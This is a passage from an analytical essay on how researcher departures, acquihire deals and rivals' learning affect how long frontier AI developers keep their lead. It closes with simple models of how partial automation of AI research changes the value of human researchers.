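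In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. Over three years, acquired workers were only about 15% more likely to leave, probably because those who disliked the new employer found out quickly.

Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because they didn't choose their new employer. People who apply to a large company have already decided that they can live with its bureaucracy, while engineers at a startup it buys often hear about the sale when everyone else does. To test this, Kim treated a company as more entrepreneurial if more of its former staff had joined other young companies. Moving to a less entrepreneurial employer increased the extra departures among acquired workers by about half in the first year. It made almost no difference to departures among ordinary hires, although more than half of them had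 made the same kind of move.

High earners among the acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but the difference appeared only after two years, perhaps because they were waiting for shares to vest. The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. But Kim found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, so mass layoffs probably don't explain the result.

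In *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, Ng and Stuart (2022) used more than 30 million resumes to compare people who joined through acquisitions of venture-backed companies with similar people the same buyers hired directly that year. They similarly found that the acquired employees left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, whom buyers usually want most.

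In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart suggests that employees may leave because a sale gives them enough money to quit, as well as because of a poor match. Kim doubts that this matters much in the Census data, because most of the money goes to founders. It could matter far more in AI, where some deals have made ordinary engineers rich.

In a license-and-hire deal, by contrast, employees can refuse the buyer's offer, and the founders usually move with the team. Kim's published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when employees had worked at the startup for longer, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. AI teams might therefore break up more slowly than Kim's 34% suggests. But engineers don't have much of a choice about the offer, because refusing it means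 staying at a company that has just lost its leaders.

### Retention at the frontier developers

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) defines the retention rate as the share of hires still at the company at the end of their second year. The last column below converts that rate into a constant yearly loss.

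| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

All these people reached their two-year mark before Meta began its hiring push in June 2025, so the table reflects a calmer market. Even then, Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire warned that some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

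The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), doesn't repeat the comparison. It reports yearly attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, but that figure includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often than recent hires.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

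These ratios depend on a company's growth as much as on its researchers' loyalty. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers and each lose 100 in a year, but one hires 200 and the other 1,100. Their ratios are 2 and 11, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so their ratios were bound to differ widely.

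If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it hired about 31 specialists in language and multimodal models for every 19 it lost. Nolan reports Zeki's finding as a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind may still have lost expertise if the newcomers were less experienced.

Zeki also counted 13 departures among the 29 authors named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. That is about 11% a year since the paper came out in 2021, the same as Anthropic's rate in SignalFire's table.

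Both firms depend on what people make public about their jobs, and staff may not update their profiles for months. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately from the rest of the company, so SignalFire left the division out of its 2026 comparison of AI developers. The 64% for Meta in 2025 therefore probably includes many people who never worked on AI. A profile also doesn't show why someone left, or whether they chose the experiments or only helped run them.

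Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for the recent departures included cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they list on the stock market. DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing to keep its knowledge from rivals, and Zeki's researchers suspect this made it less attractive to work for. If so, the rules helped drive out people who had that knowledge.

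### Noam Shazeer's 22 months at Google

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, and returned through the $2.7 billion deal of August 2024. He then led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. On June 17, 2026, about 22 months after the deal, he announced he was joining OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reported that his job there is to lead research on model architecture, the basic design of the network. Sam Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and wrote that it "only took 10 years," as quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026).

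Whether 22 months was long enough depends on what Google got in that time. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* notes his reputation as a key figure in Gemini's catching up with ChatGPT, but a very large team built Gemini. If Google spent $20 billion a year on research compute, an assumption for the sake of the sum, its new staff would have had to make that compute about 7% more productive to repay the price before Shazeer left:

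$2.7 billion ÷ ($20 billion × 22/12) ≈ 7%

About 30 people moved to Google, which also received a license, so one person did not have to make that extraordinary contribution alone. Any of the 30 who are still there continue to earn back the cost.

Nolan reported that Google's other two Gemini leaders, Dean and Vinyals, quit soon afterward, in August 2026, to start a company called Discovery Loop with two colleagues. Dean had worked at Google for 27 years, so Google was also having trouble keeping senior people it had not hired through a deal.

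### Other departures, and some people who stayed

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

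Luke Metz has changed jobs faster. He left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in January 2026, during a run of departures from the startup (Fortune, 2026). Fried reported that he joined Meta in August. Axios counted four Thinking Machines co-founders who had left within a year by then, including Lilian Weng, who was reportedly also returning to OpenAI. Losing that many leaders probably hurts a startup more than a company with thousands of researchers.

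Sometimes the employer ends the arrangement. Meta let the Virtue AI team go after about three months, even though, as Gold noted, the startup was reputable enough to have worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards agency. Those exits would look the same as resignations on an online profile.

Some people hired through deals have stayed. Mustafa Suleyman moved from Inflection to Microsoft in March 2024, and *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) still described him as the head of Microsoft AI in late November 2026. Ali Farhadi, not Suleyman, leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds its frontier models (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Alexandr Wang was still running Meta's AI work when Metz arrived.

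| Who | Employer and arrival | How they arrived | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue AI team | Meta, June 2026 | Team hire | About 3 months; Meta ended it |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, January 2026 | Ordinary rehire | About 7 months |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, August 2024 | License-and-hire deal | About 22 months |
| John Jumper | DeepMind, 2017 | Ordinary hire | Nearly 9 years |
| Alexandr Wang | Meta, June 2025 | Share purchase and hire | At least 14 months |
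| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft, March 2024 | License-and-hire deal | At least 32 months |

Famous researchers are a poor sample for judging how long hired researchers stay, because they get more offers than their colleagues and newspapers seldom report on the ones who stay. Andrew Tulloch and Jiahui Yu made news when they left Meta after 11 and 14 months respectively, but most of the engineers who came to Google from Character.AI or Windsurf have attracted no attention, whether they stayed or left.

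### What a researcher can take

A researcher who leaves keeps her general skill and, in practice, her memory of which methods failed. She may also bring people with her. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists among the things that make top researchers valuable. When colleagues follow, as Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper, some of what Britain's competition authority called "collective know-how" moves from the old employer to the new one. Kim cites research showing that when teams of inventors lost a member, the remaining members did markedly worse for years.

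A departing researcher who takes code, model weights, training data or the records of thousands of experiments risks a lawsuit or prison. She also loses access to the old employer's chips and the software that runs them. Someone who has spent years adapting training methods to Google's own chips could not use part of that knowledge at a company with different equipment.

Much of a team's work can remain available to others after its researchers leave, as with AlphaFold. DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, and it has since dissolved the team. Researchers outside DeepMind were already developing the published work further, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Anthropic could learn how AlphaFold works without hiring Jumper, so it presumably hired him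 for his future work.

### Evidence from people who changed jobs

Companies seem to gain from the know-how of people they hire. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 US companies. They estimated how much a company's output rose when it hired AI workers from employers that had invested heavily in AI, after allowing for its own staff and capital. Adjusted for the number of workers, the gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain from other information technology.

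Almost all of this benefit came from hiring people whose previous employers had few layers of management and tested ideas through quick experiments. Wang and colleagues think these workers had learned a wider range of skills. For comparison, they cite Tambe and Hitt (2014), who estimated that hiring experienced staff in ordinary information technology gave companies a productivity gain worth 20–30% of what the previous employers had earned from their own investment.

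Most companies in the AI study use AI but don't build frontier models, so the size of the effect may be different at frontier labs. A successful company might also attract good AI workers while growing more productive for some other reason. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect hiring but should otherwise have little effect on productivity.

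In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Singh and Agrawal measured how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring her. Citations rose by about 219%, but almost half of the increase came from the inventor building on her own work. Her role in the increase also diminished surprisingly slowly. If AI researchers are similar, their new colleagues learn less from them than the employer hopes, and the employer loses much of the benefit when they leave.

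Stars may also do worse after a move. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 leading stock analysts and found that the performance of those who changed employers fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later. In related research by Groysberg, analysts who moved with their teammates did better. Writing stock reports differs greatly from training models, but an AI researcher depends at least as much on colleagues and internal software, which is a good reason to hire teams.

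### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Nobody has directly measured how long AI researchers' knowledge stays useful to rivals. The best clue is the six-month delay that DeepMind introduced in 2025 for some sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind presumably thought that rivals would gain much less from those papers after six months. But researchers want to publish, so the delay was probably a compromise, and DeepMind may never publish its most valuable methods. Its garden leave of six months to a year suggests that the knowledge stays useful for somewhat longer than six months.

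At a reasonable guess, detailed knowledge of a training run loses half its value every six to twelve months. Knowing which broad approaches failed may stay useful for about two years, until methods or equipment change enough to make a failed idea worth trying again. The table shows what different half-lives would mean for the two employers, assuming a steady decline.

| Half-life | Value left after 12 months of garden leave | Share of total value the new employer gets in 12 months | Share it gets in 22 months |
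|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| 24 months | 71% | 29% | 47% |

The last two columns assume that the researcher starts her new job immediately. If her inside knowledge loses half its value every six months, the new employer gets three-quarters of the benefit in the first year, so it loses little of it if she then leaves. With a year of garden leave, the new employer would miss most of the benefit.

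Basic ideas stay useful much longer than training details. Shazeer helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. The transformer is still useful, but it stopped giving Google an advantage once everyone could read about it. The details of Gemini's training that Shazeer remembered in June 2026 are probably already losing their value to OpenAI.

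## Does holding the best researchers keep a developer ahead?

A developer stays ahead only if it finds new methods faster than its rivals learn its old ones. Its researchers affect both rates, because they find the new methods and take knowledge of some old ones with them when they leave.

### A simple model of a lead

Suppose a leading developer adds g months of private know-how each year, meaning methods that would take its rivals g months to work out for themselves. Over the same year, the rivals learn a share s of the lead it already had. The lead stops changing when these two amounts are equal:

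s × lead = g, so lead = g ÷ s

Nobody has measured g or s, so these numbers are only an illustration. With g = 6 and s = 0.75, the lead settles at 8 months. If the leader cuts s to 0.5, perhaps by keeping more of its staff, the lead grows to 10 months after one year and 11 after two, then settles at 12.

A researcher who leaves for a rival raises s, because she takes know-how with her. She also lowers g, because her old employer loses the discoveries she would have made.

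| Situation | g | s | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0.75 | 8 months |
| Fewer people leave | 6 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| Several key people leave | 5 | 0.8 | About 6 months |
| Nobody leaves, but rivals learn in other ways | 6 | 0.4 | 15 months |

Rivals can learn a lot without hiring anyone. They read papers, talk to suppliers who work with several developers, and train their own models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also helps. DeepSeek's mostly home-trained team, for example, built a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. So even if the leader kept all its researchers, s would stay above zero.

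Secrecy can backfire in this model. A developer that cuts s from 0.75 to 0.6 by hiding projects from its own staff gains only if g stays above 4.8. Below that, its researchers lose more from not knowing about each other's work than its rivals lose from not knowing about it.

### How large the leads are now

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

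A company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models does. Epoch AI's list of records shows OpenAI in first place from December 11, 2025 to June 9, 2026, with four models in a row. That lead lasted only half as long as GPT-4's.

The top of the ranking is now very close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI had drawn level by November 26, so Anthropic was alone in first place for less than three weeks, according to Parekh's (2026) comparison of the two companies in the newsletter *AI*.

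Other developers are further behind. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from June 2026 and shows how long before each model's release another company had first reached the same score.

| Developer and model | Release in 2026 | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 weeks |
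| Meta, Muse Spark | April 8 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | April 17 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |

These lags are rough because the scores have wide margins of error. GLM-5.2's true score could be from about 149 to 160. Epoch AI's own average lag for the best models with downloadable weights is shorter, at four months for the period since January 2026.

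The lags also depend on when a company releases a model. Google was two weeks behind in February but much further behind by early September, when its new Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the leaders (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A developer that trails the leader can still take some of its business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so the result probably overstates how well its model compares.

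In the simple model, a four-month lead could mean that g is 3 and s is 0.75, or that g is 2 and s is 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the size of the lead how much of it depends on keeping people. To find out, we need to look at what happened when people moved.

### Where AI workers go

The largest study of these moves, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers far more than frontier AI developers. It uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, analyzing the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately. It counts a move as an AI move if the title or description of the job the person left contained at least one of 213 AI-related terms.

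The top tenth of companies made 73.0% of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. AI hiring was still less concentrated than hiring of other workers, for whom the top tenth's share stayed near 83%.

Companies that had hired many AI workers also found it easier to hire more. Li and colleagues estimate that in the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones. The equivalent figure for other workers is about nine times. This advantage is small, and it could simply mean that some employers remain attractive to workers over time.

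Yet the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Here a company ranks high if it hires from other high-ranking companies. The table shows the average share of companies in the top tenth that were still there a year later.

| Market | AI workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
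| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

If the American rates held and no company regained its place, 38% of the top AI employers would still be at the top after three years, compared with 74% in the network of other workers. Some of this turnover may be chance, because fewer people make AI moves and a handful of moves can change a company's rank.

The study can't settle the question for frontier developers. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed companies, and its top ten for the United States in 2022 includes Walmart and General Motors. The top tenth of the American network contains more than 200 companies, so Google and Meta could have stayed near the top every year while smaller employers entered and left that group. The data also end before Meta's pay war and before most companies used generative AI.

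Li and colleagues found that a better position in the network tended to come before a higher valuation. Companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't, and their revenue grew, but the evidence of higher profits was weak. But good prospects may attract both researchers and investors, in which case the hiring didn't cause the gain.

### OpenAI and Google after their departures

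Losing top researchers does not always end a developer's lead quickly. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and built the longest lead on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic first topped the index in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three and a half years after the split. It didn't lead again until June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, according to the news site ProPakistani.

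Money and compute explain much of the delay. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing, and its remaining staff knew how GPT-3 worked. Anthropic also knew a great deal, but it spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. Its compute commitments now exceed OpenAI's, at about $895 billion against $750 billion in Parekh's comparison. Anthropic was also further along early on than its public releases showed, because it had trained a first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back.

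OpenAI kept losing senior people, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in 2024 and the seven researchers Meta named in June 2025. It still set six of the eight records on Epoch AI's list between August 2025 and June 2026. A company that large can evidently replace even famous researchers. But OpenAI might have led by more if they had stayed, and the group it lost in 2020 eventually caught up with it.

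Google lost both the researchers who invented the transformer and its lead, but their departures probably weren't the main reason it fell behind. All eight people who wrote the 2017 transformer paper had left by 2023. Most of them founded or joined startups, and only Łukasz Kaiser went straight to OpenAI, in 2021. OpenAI had already learned the idea from the published paper and used it in its first GPT model, released in June 2018, when most of the eight still worked at Google.

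Management also affected whether Google stayed ahead. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but was reluctant to release it. That reluctance was one reason the researcher Noam Shazeer left that year, and it also meant Google missed its chance to be first.

Google later recovered without most of the eight. It merged its two main AI labs in 2023, and it had its own chips and enormous amounts of data. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index in November 2025 and held it for about three weeks. Shazeer had returned by then, which may have helped, but Google's compute would have made it a strong competitor anyway.

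### Microsoft after Inflection

Microsoft released its first high-end in-house models in August 2025, about 17 months after it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.

The team did more than continue work on Inflection's software. In 2024 The Information reported that MAI-1, a large model then in training, was Microsoft's own, although it might use the startup's data and other technology. Microsoft trained the preview version it released in 2025 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Suleyman called "a tiny cluster", according to Warren, a reporter at The Verge.

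By autumn 2026 Microsoft's models were much better. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that Suleyman told employees MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute. A base model has been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions and solve problems.

In November Suleyman also reported that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). Parekh puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.83, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and an unreleased OpenAI model near 0.73. Microsoft had therefore caught up with a model OpenAI had released by mid-July, but not with OpenAI's newest ones.

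Microsoft now competes largely on price. Its coding model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

It is hard to know how much the Inflection hires contributed to this progress. Microsoft had little reason to hurry because it could sell OpenAI's models, and until 2025 its contract with OpenAI limited its own work on the most advanced systems. It then bought far more compute. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the company's June 2026 keynote, states, "Intelligence is now a function of compute." But compute can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft matched OpenAI's model with a quarter as much.

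Better methods must have made up the difference, and they may have come from several places. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's frontier team, didn't come from Inflection. Microsoft also has technical information about OpenAI's models that other rivals lack, and Suleyman's comparisons relied on it, 凤凰网 reported. Some of the know-how may therefore have come through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI rather than through hiring.

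### Startups with famous founders

Anthropic has been unusually successful for a startup founded by star researchers. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also had well-known founders, but all three lost them to large companies through license-and-hire deals within a few years.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Both companies raised billions of dollars, but neither is among the record-setters on Epoch AI's list, which runs to June 2026. This may be an unfair test of Safe Superintelligence, which announced at its founding that it wouldn't sell products before reaching its goal. Thinking Machines lost several co-founders within a year, and both companies had much less compute than the developers their founders had left.

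Elon Musk's xAI didn't have that problem. It started in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, and built huge data centers very quickly. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, scored 147.1, less than half a point below the record OpenAI had set a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly seven and a half times as much compute as training GPT-5, which scored three points higher, but calls both compute figures speculative.

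Experienced people and plenty of chips brought xAI close to the frontier in two years, but by April 2026 it was eight months behind. The departure of many staff, Musk's management or weaker training data may have contributed, but outsiders can't separate these causes.

Unlike most of the others, Anthropic's founders had already built a leading model together. They took their shared know-how as a team with them, and investors later gave them enough compute to use it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company.

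### Does concentrating talent prolong a lead or shorten it?

The best argument that keeping top researchers prolongs a lead is that they have tacit knowledge. If a developer keeps the few people who remember its failed experiments, its rivals have to repeat those failures at their own expense. Ambitious researchers also want to work where they can get the most compute. A leader with the most chips can hire better people, get more from them, and use the revenue from their models to buy more chips.

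The record of the past year and a half partly supports the idea that holding the best researchers keeps a developer ahead. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set new highs on Epoch AI's index, although Meta and xAI spent enormous sums trying. But the three companies also started with more experience and, in most cases, more compute. A leading company can also keep its staff more easily, so low turnover can be a result of success as well as a cause.

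The opposite argument is that gathering the best people in one place prepares them to become competitors. They learn from each other, and each can leave with much of what the group knows. High pay gives them enough money to quit, and their employer's success makes investors willing to back them. OpenAI trained or employed the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

A leader also gains less from each additional star researcher, because it can run only so many large experiments. Its hundredth may add little, but she still learns its secrets and may take them to a rival. If a round of expensive hiring raised g from 6 to 6.3 and s from 0.75 to 0.8, the lead would shrink from 8 months to 7.9. In this model, hiring lengthens a lead only if it raises g by a larger percentage than s.

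Researchers' pay has never been higher, yet in 2026 first place on the index changes hands within months or even weeks. Such short leads make it doubtful that a developer can secure a lasting advantage by collecting researchers. A company that lost most of its researchers would probably fall behind quickly, but when every strong developer has enough good people, a developer gains only a small advantage from hiring a few more.

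Hiring from rivals seems to help followers more than leaders. For example, it probably helped Meta catch up on reasoning models. A leader is already ahead overall, so the people it hires from rivals can teach it only what those rivals do better.

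## Does automating AI research make human researchers more or less decisive?

AI agents could change what a top researcher is worth by taking over most of a research team's work. The people who do the rest might then matter more, because all the other work would depend on them. But agents might learn to do that work too, which would leave developers little reason to compete for top researchers.

### Why partial automation can make people more valuable

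Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code, running experiments and watching them takes 90 days, and choosing the experiments and interpreting the results takes 10. AI then does the 90 days' work ten times faster, while people still do the rest:

90 ÷ 10 + 10 = 19 days

The project now finishes about 5.3 times faster, and the human part's share of the time has grown from 10% to about 53%. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days.

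A researcher who could do the human part in nine days instead of ten used to shorten a 100-day project by 1%. Now that agents have cut the project to 19 days, the same day saved shortens it by 5.3%. She can also start a second project while agents work on the first. Each project takes ten days of her attention, so with enough compute she could finish ten times as many projects as someone who had to do all 100 days of work herself.

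The conclusion reverses when AI can also do the human part. The table shows how the human share of the time depends on how much of the work only people can do and how fast AI does the rest.

| Work only people can do | Speed of AI on the rest | Length of project | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Tenfold | 19 days | 53% |
| 5 days | Twentyfold | 9.75 days | 51% |
| 1 day | Tenfold | 10.9 days | 9% |
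| None | Tenfold | 10 days | 0% |

People become more of a bottleneck as AI gets faster, but less of one as it learns to do more kinds of work. In the second row, these two effects almost cancel out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same two effects. When technology improves by 1%, each unit of compute supplies η% more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. People remain important only while η is large enough relative to μ.

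Nobody knows the real shares. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a frontier developer's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A list like this could eventually provide an estimate to replace the invented 90%, but the ratings are judgments and don't show how much time each task takes.

Adding up days also misses the damage that one bad step can do. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) calculates a product's quality by multiplying together the quality of every step. This kind of model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a project has ten steps, each done to a quality of 90%. The quality of the whole is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If machines raise nine of the steps to 99%, the whole rises to 82%. Improving the last, human step from 90% to 99% would have added 3.5 percentage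 points before automation, and now it adds 8.2. The worker also has more time to improve that step. The paper concludes that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that forecasts which simply count automated tasks will exaggerate job losses.

But a step can go to AI even when a person would do it better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, studied work in which AI can carry out several steps in a row. In a job with three steps, for example, AI might do the first and third for $1 each, while the second costs $5 if a person does it and $7 if AI does. If briefing the person costs $3 and passing her work back to the AI costs another $3, the job costs $13 with her and $9 with AI alone. Demirer and colleagues found that companies' use of AI fits this pattern, because a step is more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do. A researcher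 who makes one good decision in the middle of an automated project is in the same position, and she keeps her role only if her decision is better than the AI's by more than the cost of briefing her and passing her work back.

### Can extra labor make up for scarce compute?

The 100-day example leaves out compute. Agents that write code ten times faster may soon have more experiments ready than the chips can run. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input to production, such as research labor, can replace another, such as compute. Economists often use a formula that keeps this number constant:

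F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, and L is research labor, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of the software-progress formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt. A shortage of either input limits what the other can achieve when σ is below 1, but plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other when σ is above 1.

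The next table gives compute and labor equal weight and starts from one unit of each.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Gain from doubling compute, once labor is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 41% |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 17% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double output. That is bad for researchers whose main skill is writing code, which AI has made plentiful, but good for those with research taste, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more chips. A team with tenfold labor increases its output by 83% if it gets twice as much from its compute, but by only 5% if it doubles its labor.

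Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company changed its compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. For example, if wages double relative to that price and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

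Two versions of the model gave very different estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. One estimate was 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. The other was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

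The two versions rest on different assumptions about what researchers need. The first counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as expected if compute can replace labor. The second counts experiments close to the size of the latest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Wages still became a smaller share of research costs, which suggests that companies couldn't replace experiments with more staff.

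The second version seems closer to how frontier developers work, since they have to check that a change that helps a small model also helps larger ones. But it rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

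Nobody has published a better estimate since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that developers randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

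The most direct evidence on how much research AI already does comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how agents perform on work that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Longer tasks needed more human help. In an earlier set of figures, which OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one intervention (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

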